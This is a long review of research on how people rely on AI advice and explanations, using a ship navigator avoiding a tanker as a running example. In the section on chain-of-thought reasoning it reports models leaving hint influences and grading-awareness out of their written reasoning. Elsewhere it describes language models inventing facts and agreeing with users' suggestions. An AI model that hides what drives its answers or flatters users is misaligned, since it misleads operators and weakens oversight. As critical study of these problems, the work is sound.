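If people accept explanations without thinking, an interface could make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions, with 199 people recruited online. Participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. In one design, they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to ask for it.

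Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the designs did least for those who were probably most likely to accept advice without checking it.

*Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of the field, predicts that cognitive forcing will both reduce excessive trust and improve joint performance, but one does not guarantee the other. In the earlier 100 simulated encounters, the navigator corrected 15 of 20 mistakes after right advice, kept 4 of 10 right answers after wrong advice and made 79 right decisions in all. Suppose a forced delay makes the navigator more sceptical, so that the navigator corrects only 12 mistakes but keeps 7 right answers.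 The total is still 79, but the navigator now accepts wrong advice 3 times instead of 6 and rejects right advice 8 times instead of 5. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the total harm falls from 65 units to 38. If both do equal harm, the total stays at 11 units and the delay has no benefit.

Deciding first can also cause underreliance. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of experiments, notes that answering before seeing the AI's explanation may prepare people mentally, but may also anchor them to their first answer and make them engage less with the AI. People do not always keep their first answer, though. Everyone in the bird experiment decided first, yet experts abandoned most of their right answers when wrong advice came with three matching photographs. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still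 have helped, but it did not prevent overreliance.

Other ways of prompting thought have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six interface designs and found no significant improvement in accuracy when the AI asked questions or when the interface encouraged people to assess themselves. Bansal and colleagues tried an "adaptive" explanation, which highlighted evidence for the recommended answer when the AI was confident and for the two most likely answers when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain cases, where it made most of its mistakes, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's. When the interface always showed evidence for both answers, fewer people rated the explanations as useful.

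On the bridge, deciding first suits the encounter in which the tanker is still 10 miles away. The system could ask the navigator to mark an intended turn on the chart before it displays its own. The navigator would probably look out of the window, and might take the fishing boat's lights into account before seeing a recommendation that ignores them. When the tanker is two miles away, the same request would use up time needed for the turn. If the system steers by itself, a navigator who decided first on every manoeuvre would take back most of the work the system was supposed to do.

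### Giving evidence without a recommendation

Leaving recommendations out of an interface can avoid persuading people to accept them. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, tested this with a task in which every participant chose unmanned vehicles for a series of missions, some with recommendations and some without. Separate groups received no additional information about the options, a medium amount or a large amount. The information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

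Without recommendations, participants were better at telling accurate information from inaccurate information, apparently because they examined it more closely. But their final choices were less accurate and slower, and they found the system less usable. Additional information significantly improved accuracy only when it came with a recommendation.

The result probably depends on how good the advice is and how hard the task is without it. If a recommendation is usually right and comparing the options is hard, people lose more by going without it than they gain from closer scrutiny. A navigator with a chart of predicted tracks can choose a safe turn more easily than a student can compare several vehicles' speeds, fuel use and capabilities. Navigators might therefore lose less without a recommendation, though no experiment here tested that.

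An interface can also steer people without making a recommendation, as a study of intensive-care doctors shows. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor had an AI display for three of the patients and none for the fourth. The researchers built seven displays from information such as unusual features of the patient, predicted risk, and what other clinicians had done in similar cases. Only one recommended a treatment outright.

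All the displays for one patient mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, whether or not they recommended them. Twelve of the 19 doctors who saw a display considered diuretics, and nine of those twelve chose to give them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them. With so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that merely showing an option can lead doctors to consider it. This can help a doctor who has overlooked a good treatment, but it can also lead a doctor to choose a bad one.

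For another patient, a display of unusual features showed a history of heart valve disease, normally a reason for caution with fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw it looked for further evidence, found a recent scan showing no current valve disease, and decided that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre. Checking the warning and ruling it out had made some doctors more willing to give fluids. Here, showing the evidence seems to have prompted doctors to investigate, which the explanations in the eye-tracking study failed to do.

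Some of the reasoning was less careful. Some doctors who saw a surprising recommendation thought up new justifications for it and then followed it. Others dropped their own plans when they saw that few clinicians had done the same, although a common treatment is not necessarily the best one. Sivaraman and colleagues could not say which of these changes were improvements, because they had chosen difficult patients with no clearly right answer and did not set out to measure the quality of decisions. Their study therefore can't establish whether any display reduced overreliance. It also did not compare how much time each display added or how much underreliance it caused.

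Several of the doctors said that a list of unusual features would help only after they had formed their own impression, or when a patient was failing to improve. They also disliked displays that listed treatments they considered unrealistic, or that had too little data on the treatment they favoured. Professionals may find it more acceptable to decide first if the AI then helps them check their plan, for example by pointing out a feature they may have missed, than if it proposes a competing plan.

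A collision-avoidance system could work similarly by letting the navigator choose a turn and then marking anything on the chart that conflicts with it. It would not mark the fishing boat, and the navigator might take the absence of marks as approval. A designer would need to test for this before replacing recommendations with evidence.

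## Explanations given in conversation by language models

When a chart has no conflicts marked, the navigator may wonder whether the system checked that area. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write plausible answers, would let the navigator ask.

In the usual design, a detection or planning system makes the recommendation, not the language model, and separate software calculates explanations such as feature attributions and counterfactuals. Suppose the system recommends a turn to avoid a tanker, and the navigator asks why the ship can't hold its course. The language model works out which kind of explanation fits the question, runs the software that produces it, and rewrites the result in a sentence or two. If the navigator then asks what would happen if the tanker slowed down, the model repeats these steps for the new question.

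Every stage can introduce an error:

| Stage | Possible error | On the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Missing or wrong data | The fishing boat is not on the system's list |
| Attribution | A poor estimate of what mattered | The software overstates the role of the tanker's speed |
| Reading the question | The wrong kind of explanation | The navigator asks about a slower tanker and gets an answer about the present one |
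| Writing the answer | Omission | The text mentions the tanker but not the shallow-water limit |
| Writing the answer | Invention | The text adds that the water to the right is clear |
| Writing the answer | Agreement with the user | The navigator suggests that the turn saves fuel, and the text confirms it although fuel played no part |

A language model's invented claim that the water to the right is clear is especially dangerous because it presents missing data as a fact about the sea. When the system has no track there, a chart would show an empty area that the navigator can compare with the lights outside. Agreeing with the user can do similar harm. If the navigator asks whether the lights are just buoys, a model that tends to accept users' suggestions may say yes without any data about them.

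Software could compare every ship, number and factor in the language model's explanation with the planning system's log and block any that the log doesn't contain. That would catch many invented details but few omissions, since an explanation can leave out a factor such as shallow water and still be true. Prewritten sentences with blanks for the numbers are safer, but they only answer questions the designers foresaw.

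### Loan decisions with a conversational assistant

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this design with 306 people recruited online. Each person judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Another could also open five kinds of explanation on a dashboard. A third got the same explanations by choosing questions from buttons in a scripted conversation, and a fourth by typing questions to an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4.

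| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted conversation | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Right first answers kept after wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average length of session | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

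Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and in every group it was below the 70 per cent that people would have scored by always following the AI. The extra agreement didn't help because it included almost as many wrong predictions as right ones. The averages imply that people who saw only the prediction followed about 5.3 of the 7 right predictions and 2.1 of the 3 wrong ones, while those who talked to the language model followed about 6.1 and 2.8.

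The language-model group kept significantly fewer of its correct initial answers than the dashboard group, and its trust ratings were, if anything, slightly lower. Its difference from the scripted-conversation group (11 against 23 per cent) was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that a language model misleads people more than prewritten answers do. He and colleagues added the language-model group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Each person saw only three wrong predictions, so each score for resisting them is based on three cases at most.

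To test understanding, the researchers asked participants which three factors had most influenced their decisions and compared these with the factors that had most influenced the AI's answers. The language-model group's factors matched the AI's significantly less well than those of any other group given explanations. The test is imperfect, because people can understand which factors the AI used and still prefer others. But this group agreed with the AI's answers as often as any other group did, so its members seem to have adopted the answers without adopting the reasons behind them.

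A fifth group had a scripted conversation that steered them back to the factors they had named, to encourage them to compare their reasons with the AI's. Neither their trust nor their reliance differed significantly from that of the group given the ordinary script.

The language-model group's sessions also took 28 minutes longer than the dashboard group's, or nearly three minutes more per decision. Part of the delay came from the experiment's rules, which required at least two explanations in each conversation. Even so, a delay of nearly three minutes would use up most of the time left with the tanker two miles away.

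### The drone study and its repeated figures

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) seems to extend these results to a technical job. The researchers asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. Each person used only one of three versions of the system, so the order of the versions could not affect the results. One group of 19 saw only the system's verdict, a second also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a language model, Llama 3.1, about the same explanations.

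Everyone reviewed the same 20 alerts after the event, making a decision on each before and after using the interface. The system was right about 14 of them. The researchers included wrong answers with high confidence and right answers with low confidence so that nobody could succeed just by following the system's confidence. They describe a test of whether the attributions reflected the detection system, but report no check of whether Llama's text reflected the attributions.

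Taken at face value, the accuracy figures were 62 per cent without explanations, 74 per cent with the dashboard and 71 per cent with conversation. But conversation produced the most agreement with the system. However, almost all of the figures also appear in the loan experiment. The table lists them in the order no explanation, dashboard, language model.

| | Nguyen and colleagues | He and colleagues |
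|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 in three groups | 306 in five groups |
| Accuracy | 0.62, 0.74, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.65, 0.63 |
| Agreement with the system | 0.74, 0.86, 0.89 | 0.74, 0.86, 0.89 |
| Switching to the system's answer after disagreeing | 0.31, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.31, 0.57, 0.57 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35, 0.50, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57, 0.29, 0.11 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.11 |
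| Test statistic for relative self-reliance | 38.26 | 38.26 |

Thirteen of the 15 averages are identical, as are all 15 standard deviations and all five test statistics. Two experiments with different people and tasks should not match this closely. The matching test statistics are particularly hard to explain, because test statistics grow with the number of participants. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations for relative self-reliance gives a test statistic of about 38 for the five loan groups, but only about 10 for three groups of 19.

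Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan experiment or explain the match, so their table can't count as a replication or as independent evidence about drone operators. The two accuracy figures that differ are no more reliable, because they have the same standard deviations and test statistic as the loan figures. Participants rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and trusted the two about equally, but the paper reports no significance tests for these ratings.

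### Follow-up questions, sources and contradictions

Conversation should help most when an operator doubts an answer and asks about it, but a good-sounding first answer may remove the urge to ask. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, with answers attributed to a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, and half were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

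| Theta's answer came with | People accepted it when right | People accepted it when wrong | Wanted to ask more when right | Wanted to ask more when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 34% | 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 13% | 26% |

People accepted wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, which fits the loan experiment. They also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question by more than half, even when Theta was wrong and people had the most reason to ask. The explanations may have answered some people's questions. Participants would not have received a reply to a follow-up, so the experiment can't show what a live exchange would have changed.

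Sources worked better because they made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When half the answers were wrong, people who had only sources were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who had only an explanation. If they had behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, those with only an explanation would have been right more often, at 72 per cent compared with 69. A designer has to weigh that small gain against the extra wrong answers people would accept.

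These sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who did were more often right when Theta was wrong (37 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of those who had links but didn't open them), although people who check sources may be more careful in other ways. On the bridge, the equivalent would be a link from each claim in the text to the radar or AIS data behind it. The claim that the water to the right is clear would have no data to link to, and the missing link might alert the navigator.

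People also accepted fewer of Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. They accepted 70 per cent of those answers, compared with 83 per cent when the explanations were consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions were not planted, so those three questions may also have been easier in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. On a ship, it could flag a sentence that gives a passing distance of 1.1 miles when the chart shows 0.4.

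### Longer answers and more confident readers

The length of an answer also affects people's confidence in it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. One experiment varied how sure the wording sounded and how long the explanation was. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

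Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In comparisons of a random right answer with a random wrong one, participants' confidence was higher for the right one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the briefest version. Guessing would pick the right one 50 per cent of the time.

The models had better information than their explanations conveyed. The probability that a model internally assigned to its answer, which participants never saw, identified the right answer 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 or 60 per cent for people who read the ordinary explanations. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and separated right answers from wrong ones better.

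Participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most knew little about the topics, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one. A trained navigator who reads that the system is unsure about an echo can check with binoculars, so a short answer that states the doubt first could be more useful to a navigator than it was in this experiment, though nobody tested that. The researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence afterwards, by selecting cases, so no participant used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

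### Why written reasoning may omit what determined the answer

Sometimes the language model makes the recommendation itself, and its text is the only explanation. Many recent models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' preliminary study, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly described how it had arrived at them.

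A language model generates its reasoning steps the same way as any other text, one token at a time. The steps can affect the answer because the model processes them before writing what comes next, but so can everything else in the input, whether or not the steps mention it. Training that rewards correct or well-liked answers does little to make the model list what actually influenced its answer.

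To test whether a model's stated reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models that had been released for anyone to run. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Young, the figures were 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

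These percentages are rough. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same cases produced rates up to 13 points apart. Planted hints on exam questions are also a narrow test, and a model that leaves out a hint may still describe its other reasons accurately. Even so, the lower figures suggest that people can't rely on these models for a complete account of their reasons.

Operators may see even less than the researchers did, because many products hide the chain of thought and show only a final answer. Using a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87 per cent of the hidden reasoning but only about 29 per cent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the same models gave the wrong answer suggested by the hint. The reasoning and the final answer diverged in 55 per cent of these cases, with rates for individual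 models ranging from 20 to 95 per cent.

Another approach is to compare what a model writes when it gives opposite answers to the same question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that the reasoning behind opposite answers was almost as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers, and that mainly the last step changed. Among the models tested, only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly with its answer. Similar wording does not prove that the steps were irrelevant, since one changed word can reverse an argument. But if a model can give nearly the same steps for turning right as for turning left, a navigator can't use those steps to judge which turn is safe.

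A model's written reasoning steps sometimes influence what it writes next. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and observing whether the rest of the text follows them. It argues that the steps' influence depends on how difficult the task is.

Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 sometimes reasons about being graded without putting that reasoning into words. Both companies were testing whether their models behave safely, not whether explanations help operators, but an operator who treats such text as a full account can also miss part of the model's reasoning.

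A reason that appears in the text can therefore be a useful lead for the navigator to check, but a factor that does not appear may still have decided the answer. The navigator's own opinion may be the factor most likely to cause trouble on a bridge. When the planted hint was a user's suggestion, the models that Young tested acknowledged its influence in only 54 per cent of cases. Suppose the navigator writes that a left turn looks better, and the model then recommends a left turn and cites the rules and the passing distance. This may look like independent support to the navigator, although the model has only repeated the navigator's opinion. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty stayed silent because of the same kind of false agreement.

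An interface can prevent some of this by recording the planning system's recommendation before the conversation starts and keeping it on the chart, so that nothing the navigator types can change it. If the explanation later supports a different turn, the navigator can see the conflict.

### Tests in air traffic control

Recent air traffic control projects that use language models have mostly evaluated the text the models produce. Pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud so that the controller can catch mistakes. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a language model that detects errors in these readbacks and explains them. Other language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and conciseness, and the researchers took similar accuracy scores from two of them as a sign of stability. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. *Construct validity of Claude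 Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an AI developer's safety tests, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by checking its language-model judge against ratings from human experts. This check helps establish whether the text is good, but a controller could still make a worse decision after reading a good explanation, as people in the loan experiment did when they abandoned right answers.

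*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) showed explanations to controllers but did not use a language model. The controllers thought aloud as they watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct traffic in a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. Controllers worked out from these marks that Hawk was too cautious about faster aircraft catching up with slower ones. In one case, it had reacted to a closing speed of 12 knots, which a controller called "basically nothing".

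The sessions collected comments and did not measure decisions, but the professionals in them did find a flaw in an AI system's reasoning from a few marks on a traffic display. A fluent paragraph about why the slower aircraft mattered might have helped them find the flaw sooner, or convinced them there was no flaw. None of these studies tested either possibility, or tested conversational explanations with working navigators, control-room crews or hospital staff.

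## What the system needs to know about the operator

If the navigator notices on the display that the system has no track for the fishing boat, the navigator has an accurate picture of both the sea and the system. But the system still has no track for the boat, and its next recommended turn may again lead towards it. In the earlier scoring example, only the navigator was right on two of the ten questions. No display could have raised the system's score on those two, because that requires information to pass from the navigator to the system.

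Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, define two-way transparency by applying Endsley's three levels to both sides. People and AI agents can each get the information they need about the team and the task, understand it, and project what follows from it. The operator may have several kinds of information that the system lacks:

| Kind of information | In the encounter with the tanker | How the system could get it |
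|---|---|---|
| A fact about the surroundings | There are lights from a fishing boat | The navigator marks the boat on the chart |
| A constraint | The engine crew needs a steady speed for an hour | The navigator rules out changes of speed |
| A priority | The navigator wants more room than usual | The navigator sets a minimum distance, or the system infers one from past turns |
| A plan | The ship will turn left in ten minutes to pick up a pilot | The navigator draws the turn |
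| Who has which task | The navigator is dealing with the tanker personally | The navigator selects the tanker and takes it over |
| Workload or attention | The navigator is answering a radio call | Software registers the call, or an eye tracker records gaze |

Direct entry is the most exact method. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes IMPACT, a US military project on managing unmanned vehicles, in which operators can revise the limits that a planning agent works within. But entering information takes time, and operators have to realise that the system lacks it. A display can help by showing the information the system has about the operator. The simulated squad robot described earlier displayed what it had detected its human teammates doing, so a soldier could see whether it was mistaken.

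Operators can also enter false information. If the chief officer of the Royal Majesty had entered the buoy he misidentified, and the navigation system had accepted it, the entry would have falsely confirmed the ship's position. Even a correct entry goes out of date, since a fishing boat moving at 4 knots covers a mile in 15 minutes. Storing the navigator's sightings separately from the radar tracks, with the time of each, is therefore safer than merging them into one list.

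Inferring information from actions takes no effort from the operator, but one action can have several causes. A navigator who rejects a right turn may have seen the boat, be worried about shallow water, or prefer to slow down. If the software treats the rejection as a preference, it may recommend fewer right turns and still have no record of the boat. Holder and colleagues ask whether systems give people any way to pass on the reason for a disagreement. On the bridge, a button marked "vessel not on chart" would let the navigator report the reason in a second or two.

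Physiological sensors, such as heart-rate monitors and eye trackers, can suggest that the navigator is busy or looking out of the window, but they can't detect what is out there.

### Advice that matches the controller's own style

Air traffic controllers often solve the same problem in different ways, which makes their work a good test of whether a system can learn about operators from their actions. When two aircraft are going to pass too close, a controller may turn either one, left or right, and leave more or less room between them. "Strategic conformance" is how closely a system's way of solving a problem matches the individual operator's. If controllers reject good advice because they would have solved the problem differently, they might accept more of it from a system that had learned their style.

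The first support came from MUFASA, a European project in which 16 controllers received disguised replays of their own earlier solutions, presented as automated advice. They accepted these replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded faster. But they rejected 61 of the 256 replays, nearly a quarter, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) studied why controllers would reject their own solutions. Fourteen Swedish controllers solved the same conflict four times, with the repeats hidden among other traffic scenarios. Two weeks later, they received advice based either on their own solutions or on a colleague's different but acceptable one.

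The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of matched advice and 12 of 18 pieces of unmatched advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces they received across both kinds, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Acceptance can therefore be a poor sign that the advice fits what the operator wants. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* seems to describe the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

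The controllers' consistency depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three controllers consistently turned the same aircraft to the right, but 11 consistently steered the aircraft they dealt with first either behind the other (seven) or in front of it (four). Software that recorded only which aircraft turned, and in which direction, would miss most of these habits. That and ordinary day-to-day variation may both help explain the rejected replays.

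A more ambitious European project, MAHALO, used machine learning. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports its main experiment. It involved 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom were included in the analysis. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, the controllers supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and proposed solutions to two of the same conflicts. The proposals followed the controller's own style, the group's style, or an "optimised" model that ignored controllers' preferences and aimed for safe separation with little detour.

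| | Italy, conflict A | Italy, conflict B | Sweden, conflict A | Sweden, conflict B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with the highest agreement ratings | Optimised | Depended on the display | Personal and optimised | Personal and group |
| Separation the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | 6.6 | 7.7 | 10.7 | 10.5 |

Matching therefore had no consistent benefit, probably because the personal models were poor. In Italian conflict A, controllers even tended to rate the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice, which was based on their solutions. Thirty-six solutions per controller were too few to train a reliable model, so the researchers built the personal advice by looking for patterns in each controller's six attempts at a conflict. Most controllers varied between attempts. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded the project, mentions models trained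 on controllers' performance, strategies and physiological data in its project description, but the personal advice in this experiment did not come from a trained model. The experiment is weak evidence against accurate matching because it hardly tested it.

In Italy, the optimised advice came early and aimed for a smaller separation than most controllers' own solutions, while in Sweden it came late and aimed for a larger one. Comparing "optimised" with "personal" advice therefore also meant comparing different timings and separations.

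MAHALO also varied transparency. The simplest display showed only the advised heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the fullest also stated in words how far apart the advice would keep the aircraft. Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure, and if anything controllers responded less favourably to the fuller displays. In the 2015 experiment, a richer diagram made the advice feel easier to understand, but trainees accepted the same amount of it.

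Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers who can see the intended separation can also see when it isn't the one they wanted. They split the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. With more transparency, the closer half mostly responded as well as before or better, while the other half tended to respond worse. The evidence is tentative, because the halves contained only nine or seven people. Eleven of 84 possible comparisons were significant, one of them in the opposite direction, and about four would be expected by chance. But the idea is sensible, and it implies that lower acceptance can be a sign that a display is working.

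Neither experiment showed that matched advice made traffic safer. Controllers' ratings, response times and changes to the advice measure how well the advice suited them. Matching could even reduce safety, because a system that imitates the operator also imitates the operator's mistakes. If a navigator habitually passes other ships too closely, a system that has learned this will recommend close passes, and the navigator will take the agreement as reassurance. Westin and colleagues also point out that controllers hand over to one another and need to understand what the previous controller was doing, which is harder if each has a personalised assistant. They propose starting with matched advice and moving towards better solutions as trust grows. Neither experiment tested this, and its drawback is that operators would first come to trust the system for agreeing with them.

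Letting operators set one or two preferences themselves may be more useful. The MAHALO researchers suggest separation as the best candidate. A navigator could then ask for a minimum separation of 1.5 miles, and the system would not have to guess the figure from past turns.

### Adapting to a busy or tired operator

A system can also adjust how much it does, or what it displays, to the operator's condition. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022) describes three sources for estimating that condition: circumstances such as the time of day, behaviour such as slower reactions, and physiological signals such as brain activity or heart rate.

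Fatigue changes the kind of mistake people make. In one study, professional train drivers did two simulated eight-hour shifts. When moderately tired, they did unnecessary things, such as braking more than they had to. When extremely tired, they stopped making those errors but left out many more necessary actions. In another study, people who had worked at a task for a long time became worse at directing their attention deliberately, but conspicuous events still caught their attention as well as before. A tired navigator may therefore still notice a flashing track but no longer search the chart for a missing one. A display that adapts to fatigue should point to the problem rather than add information, because extra information would need the deliberate attention that fatigue weakens.

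Most of the evidence concerns adaptive automation, which moves tasks between person and machine, rather than displays that change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. The effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
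| Trust | 0.40 | Not stated |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

Johnson found the largest gains when the operator's state triggered the change, smaller gains when an event such as an emergency triggered it, and the smallest and least consistent gains when a drop in performance triggered it. Some people disliked performance-based changes because they worried about losing control whenever their performance dropped.

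These results warrant caution. Johnson does not list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, and gives no figures for the comparison of triggers. At least two studies cited as evidence on workload are missing from the references. The three intervals have exactly the same width, which would be surprising for separate analyses of different outcomes, although the figures are approximate. Because the analysis also includes systems in which the operator decides when to switch, it can't establish how much of the benefit comes from the system's estimate of the operator.

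That estimate is often wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the navigator is overloaded for 50 of every 1,000 minutes, and that a sensor detects 80 per cent of the overloaded minutes but also raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. It will report overload in 135 of the 1,000 minutes, and 95 of those reports will be false. A sensor's accuracy is also difficult to check, because nobody can observe workload directly. Developers have to compare the sensor's readings with imperfect standards, such as questionnaires or the difficulty of the task.

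If the display changed with every report, it would change about once every seven minutes, usually for no good reason. Johnson describes one study in which automation changed modes so often that users wondered whether it was faulty. Other studies warned of the opposite mistake, in which operators fail to step in because they expect the automation to take over. Rearranging the display when the navigator is busiest also makes familiar information harder to find. A designer can reduce these problems by keeping the passing distance in the same place, changing only the amount of detail around it, and announcing each change and the reason for it.

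Operators could make the changes themselves, but Hinss and colleagues doubt that people can judge their own mental state accurately enough. As a compromise, the system can suggest a change and let the operator decide, as in the voluntary handovers of the Army experiment.

Privacy is a separate objection, and better sensors make it stronger. A record of gaze and heart rate can reveal illness, stress or poor sleep, and an employer could use it to discipline people or decide whom to promote. Crews who expected this would have good reason to avoid the sensors. Deleting the data after a few seconds would protect them, but after a collision investigators would want to know why the system had changed the display. Keeping only the system's conclusion ("high workload, 02:14") and deleting the sensor data would help, though the conclusion is still a record of how someone coped. The software in the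 Army experiment avoided body sensors by estimating workload from the tasks in progress.

### Explanations adjusted to the person

People differ in what they already know and how much they can take in, so one explanation is unlikely to suit everyone. In the RoboLeader experiments, reasons helped only people who lacked information about the new route, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the amount of reasoning should depend on what the operator knows. Since this knowledge changes during a task, the operator has to keep the system informed.

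*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, examined what AI agents should disclose and explain as they become more autonomous and as people and agents depend more on each other. In simulated tasks, the effects of transparency and explanations varied with this dependence. In morally sensitive situations, people preferred to be more involved rather than give the agent more autonomy, and they took on more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences. Verhagen also designed a firefighting robot that proposes and explains intermediate destinations as it drives towards them.

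These findings support fitting explanations to the working arrangement. For example, a navigator who has to approve each turn may need different information from one who only watches. The findings do not show that an agent should also adjust its explanations to the individual operator, and Verhagen lists adaptive agents among topics for future work.

The MAHALO researchers propose a simpler adjustment, in which the system explains why its solution is better than the one the operator prefers. If the navigator has drawn a left turn, the system can show that the turn would cross the tanker's bow, and leave out the comparison with slowing down, which the navigator never considered. The system needs only the navigator's plan, not a model of their personality or habits. A system that learned which reasons a particular navigator usually accepts could do harm by becoming more persuasive without giving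 better advice.

### Testing whether the operator improved the system's picture

Holder and colleagues, citing a 2020 paper by Chen, note that far fewer studies have examined information passing from operators to AI systems than from AI systems to operators. In 2018, Chen and colleagues wrote that the effect of operator-to-AI information on team performance remained to be seen.

The MAHALO researchers describe an earlier study in which van Rooijen and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 12 people with no experience as controllers, using that person's conflict solutions. These models predicted an individual's solutions better than models trained on everyone's data, and did best for people who solved conflicts consistently. Each person's own actions therefore made the system's estimate of their preferences more accurate. The same approach failed with the professionals in MAHALO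 because there was too little data. Neither study tested whether an operator could correct the system's representation of the traffic.

An experimenter could test that with the freezes described earlier, by comparing the system's list of vessels with the simulator's record before and after the navigator edits the list. Suppose the system misses 20 boats over a series of encounters. If navigators add 15 of them but also add four boats that don't exist, the list has nine errors instead of 20. The four imaginary boats might still push the ship into a needless detour or closer to a real boat. A comparison group that sees the same list but can't edit it would show whether the corrections led to safer turns and what navigators failed to notice while making them.

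## Designing and testing an interface, and what regulators require

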